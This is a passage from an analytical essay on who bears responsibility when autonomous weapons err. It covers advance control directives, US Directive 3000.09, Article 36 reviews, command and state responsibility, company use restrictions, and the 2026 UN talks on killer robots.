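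A log alone doesn't satisfy the tracing condition. It may prove that Captain Smith launched the munition, but if nobody told her that the munition confuses crane lorries with launchers, she didn't understand what she was launching. Training has to teach her this, and the army can test whether she has learned it. Instructors could show her pictures of ordinary traffic, ask which vehicles the munition would attack, and bar her from launching it until she gets most of them right.

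The tracing condition has a weakness here, because one person's understanding is enough to satisfy it. A factory tester might understand the munition and its moral significance perfectly but have no say in where the army sends it. For blame to be fair, someone who understands the weapon must also have the authority to refuse the launch.

### Advance control directives

The officer could record her decisions in an advance control directive, the signed document that Devitt models on a patient's instructions to doctors. The directive for the munition might state the search area, the half-hour limit, the types of launcher, and the conditions under which the munition must disarm. Devitt thinks a directive should also cover inaction. In one of her examples, an uncrewed vessel comes near a stranded boat and could help, but only by revealing its position. If nobody has decided beforehand what the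 vessel should do, it may sail on, and Devitt holds commanders responsible for such omissions too.

The medical model also shows when a signature means little. A patient's directive can be challenged if her doctors misled her, and it carries more legal weight if she discussed it with experts over a long period rather than in a single conversation. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, so an officer who received only the facts that suited someone else's plan didn't decide freely enough to be morally responsible.

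Devitt also wants armies to test whether commanders can reason about hypothetical situations and probabilities, and whether they know what will make the machine stop. An officer doesn't yet understand what she is signing if she thinks a 5 per cent error rate means that 5 per cent of attacks hit civilians. The share of attacks that hit civilians also depends on how many launchers are on the road.

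Medical directives began in the 1970s as a way for patients to refuse unwanted treatment. Devitt cites evidence that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. Her reply is stronger for a half-hour search than for an underwater vehicle that travels for months. On a mission that long, the machine's directive should expire unless someone renews it.

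The comparison also fails in a way that planning can't fix, because a patient consents to what doctors will do to her own body, while the commander signs for what a weapon may do to people who never agreed to it. Devitt accepts that the commander doesn't face the patient's physical risk, but answers that the commander risks blame and lasting moral distress. The directive is still useful without consent because it gives an inquiry a record of what the commander knew, what she allowed, and who advised her.

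### Whether people keep their judgement

The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects that people who work with such systems may lose the judgement that meaningful human control relies on. She argues that AI-enabled weapons present people as objects to classify and work so fast that they leave little time for doubt, so operators come to treat killing as a technical problem. An officer might then know how the munition works but no longer appreciate what it means to use it. The tracing condition would fail even though a trained person was in charge at every stage.

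Devitt shares part of this worry. She expects people who can't keep up with a machine to feel powerless, and perhaps to avoid intervening for fear of blame. She also warns against reducing ethical decisions to box-ticking. Her proposal moves the decision to a calmer moment, but Schwarz's objection still partly applies, because commanders would prepare their directives in simulations, where the people killed also appear as symbols on a screen.

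Armies can measure this kind of erosion in officers' judgment and change the conditions that cause it. An army could ask officers to judge cases before they see the computer's answer, including some where the right choice is to call off an attack that looks lawful. It could repeat the test after a month and after a year. If the officers got worse, it could give them other work for a while, slow the system down, or stop using it. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which gives some reason to think that preparation helps, although they hadn't spent months working with a weapon.

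Schwarz could answer that an army in a hurry will set easy tests, and that no score can measure whether an officer still takes killing seriously. She would be right to doubt that armies will maintain control just because they can. But a ministry that sees its officers' judgement declining can be blamed for the result if it chooses to leave them at their screens.

### The American directive

Some of these requirements already bind American officials through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version took effect in January 2023 and was still in force in the spring of 2026. Congress requires the department to report any change to the directive, with reasons, within 30 days. The directive exempts mines, although its definition of an autonomous weapon, read literally, covers landmines.

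The best-known rule in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that no single level is appropriate for every weapon, and that the rule doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A person can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and how to use it. This flexibility suits a department that buys both ship-defence guns and loitering munitions, but it also lets an official call almost any level appropriate.

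The detailed rules leave less room for interpretation, and they reach three of the design choices discussed so far:

- **Human override:** trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and people must be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.
- **Limits on the mission:** tests must check that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. A munition that kept searching after its half-hour would fail.
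- **Decision rules:** if machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it has to go through testing again. A gun that adjusted its weights after every vehicle would need new tests almost constantly.

The directive also makes particular officials answerable. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters formal development, it must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field it, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. After a mistaken attack, investigators would therefore know whose approvals to examine. The inquiries into Patriot and Aegis hardly considered such approvals.

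The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, though the department now has to notify Congress. A bigger limitation is that the directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it and a foreign victim can't sue an official for ignoring it.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. (The non-profit Article 36 is named after this rule.) The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

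If a weapon is reviewed during development, engineers can still change its sensor, target profile and decision rule. If the lorry-hunting munition can't distinguish a launcher from a crane, lawyers could approve it only for areas without civilian traffic. Officials can then write that restriction into the manual and, better still, into the software. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a 2026 briefing by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI that treats military procurement as the stage at which states conduct these reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

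The duty falls on the state, and within it on the officials who carry out the review and those who supply the evidence. If engineers hide a bad test result, the lawyers may approve a weapon they would otherwise have rejected. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so it doesn't excuse a commander who later uses the weapon somewhere else.

Outsiders can rarely check how well a state reviews its weapons, because the protocol doesn't require it to publish the reviews. A review may also go out of date if the weapon's software keeps learning. A state can deal with this by treating the weapon as new after a major change in its decision rule, but states don't agree on how large the change must be.

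### What a commander must have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a crime for failing to stop her subordinates from committing it. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires that she had effective control over the forces, that she knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known", and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. The United States, Russia and Israel aren't parties to the statute, but customary law contains a similar doctrine.

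The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't apply when a munition attacks the wrong lorry, because a munition isn't a subordinate in the legal sense and can't commit a crime without intentions. An operator who keeps sending munitions over refugee columns in the hope of killing refugees commits a crime. The commander is also responsible if she knew, or should have known, and did nothing.

In most cases a court would have to look at the commander's own decision to launch. Under the same statute, the main crimes of attacking civilians require intent, and the crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires her to know that the harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who accepts a 33 per cent chance of a false match, when she could easily have reduced it to 3 per cent, may be reckless without meeting either requirement. Her own country may punish her for negligence under military law,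 but an international court might acquit her.

This gap in criminal liability differs from the one Sparrow describes, because a person who launches a reckless attack may still deserve much of the blame for the deaths. States could close the legal gap by making reckless attacks an international crime.

Command responsibility affects the design of a weapon's logs and reporting more than its sensors. If the ground station sends a commander a report of every false match, she can't plausibly claim that she didn't know about them. A commander might therefore prefer a weapon that keeps no records. The "should have known" standard reduces this temptation, since a court can ask why she didn't demand reports, but requiring every weapon to keep records would remove it more reliably.

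### When the state answers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts any of their members. Additional Protocol I makes a state that breaks the laws of war liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. If the army sent the munition over a busy road without taking feasible precautions, the state broke the law even if no officer intended any harm. The state can therefore be responsible for the actions of the reckless officer whom an international court might acquit.

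State responsibility covers every design choice indirectly. A government can't excuse itself by arguing that the software chose the target, because its forces acquired the software and launched the weapon. It also can't avoid responsibility by showing that fifty people each made a small mistake. This makes state responsibility the best legal answer to the problem of many hands, although it doesn't identify a person who deserves blame, only a state.

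State responsibility requires a breach of the law. If the army took every feasible precaution and the munition hit a civilian lorry anyway, the state may owe nothing. Families usually also need their own government to bring the claim, and there may be no international court with jurisdiction over it. The families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 waited eight years for a settlement, even though Iran had diplomats and lawyers to pursue it. A family without an effective government would have a much harder time.

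### Companies that restrict military use

None of these rules deals directly with the company that wrote the software. In early 2026 that company's role became the subject of a public dispute in the United States. Anthropic, an AI company, prohibited customers from using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The US government pressed Anthropic to change these terms. OpenAI, a competitor, reportedly reached an agreement with the Pentagon under which its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. The US military continued to use Claude during its war on Iran.

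Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, not manual control. If "required" in OpenAI's reported condition means required by American policy, the condition may rule out very little.

A government can argue that voters, through the people they elect, should decide how an army fights, and that private companies shouldn't, just as a cartridge maker doesn't choose which targets soldiers may shoot at. This is a good objection when a company restricts how the army uses its model merely because it disagrees with a war. It is weaker when the company knows the model isn't reliable enough for the task, because the restriction is then like a bridge's weight limit, and overruling it wouldn't make the model any more reliable.

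The company can also decline to sell. If it sells the model with a warning, much of the responsibility moves to the army, as with Sparrow's programmers. If it drops the restriction to keep the contract and says nothing about the error rate, it shares the blame.

### The UN elements of September 2026

The UN expert group's September 2026 report contains "elements of an instrument", provisions that states could later turn into a treaty or a weaker document. The chair's summary of them appears in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The provisions affirm that the laws of war apply, and require control and human judgement to ensure that armed forces comply with the law. They also set out ways to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and likely effects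 in different circumstances. The last group of provisions covers responsibility and accountability.

The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects nearly matches one of the two parts of the tracing condition. The other part, that they appreciate what those effects mean morally, is harder to find. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the text dropped references to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

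Cutting the word "traceability" makes it easier for a ministry to argue that the elements don't require a log of each attack by the munition. With "design and development" also gone, the elements focus more on the officer who launches the weapon than on the engineers who chose its sensor. The chair's account suggests that the loss is only partial, since some of the measures to reduce risk apply before anyone uses the weapon.

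Negotiators also argued over the word "control". In March 2026 the American delegation opposed "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations thought too weak. Good faith describes an officer's state of mind, so an officer who sincerely believed that a munition would spare civilian lorries could satisfy that wording with no control over whether it did. The adopted elements refer to both control and human judgement.

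In a statement about the draft on 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two control measures: an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate it. Under the first, the munition's software couldn't enlarge the search area when it found nothing. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, Türkiye understood one paragraph on control to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorized, and said the elements don't require constant direct control at every phase. On that reading, the half-hour search could comply, but not if the munition extended the search itself.

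Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a statement in the March draft that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. That rules out blaming the munition, but it doesn't establish which person should be held responsible. The draft also referred to a "chain of human command and control", which points to commanders more clearly than to manufacturers.

The elements don't bind anyone yet. Several paragraphs use the word "must", but Türkiye said for the record that it reads these as restating obligations states already have. It also said the report doesn't require anyone to share source code or training data. If other states took the same view, investigators from the victims' country might know which officer launched a munition but have no way to examine the software that chose the lorry.

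### A mandate to "develop" rules

The report went to a Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which the expert group meets. The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

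Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted more and proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries favoured such rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the seven countries' proposal.

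At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons fully, that they could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should decide how its people control them. The United States also prefers national guidelines, and wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. At the same meeting, Austria replied that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that armies would otherwise come to depend on the weapons before a protocol was agreed.

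Russia is right that existing law applies to the munition. An army that sends it over a crowded road already breaks the law. But the general duty to take precautions doesn't specify how long a munition may search, what it must record, or what its operator has to know. Two ministries could both claim to follow that duty even if one limited searches to half an hour and the other allowed two days. A treaty could set common requirements, which an inquiry could use to judge both the officials who bought the weapon and the officer who launched it.

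A treaty could also fail to bind the states that matter most. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reported that the expert group's chair warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the Geneva talks failed. Those countries could agree on stricter rules without opponents blocking them, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out. According to the same article, several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because they feel threatened by Russia. States may therefore leave a ban they have joined when they think they need the weapon.
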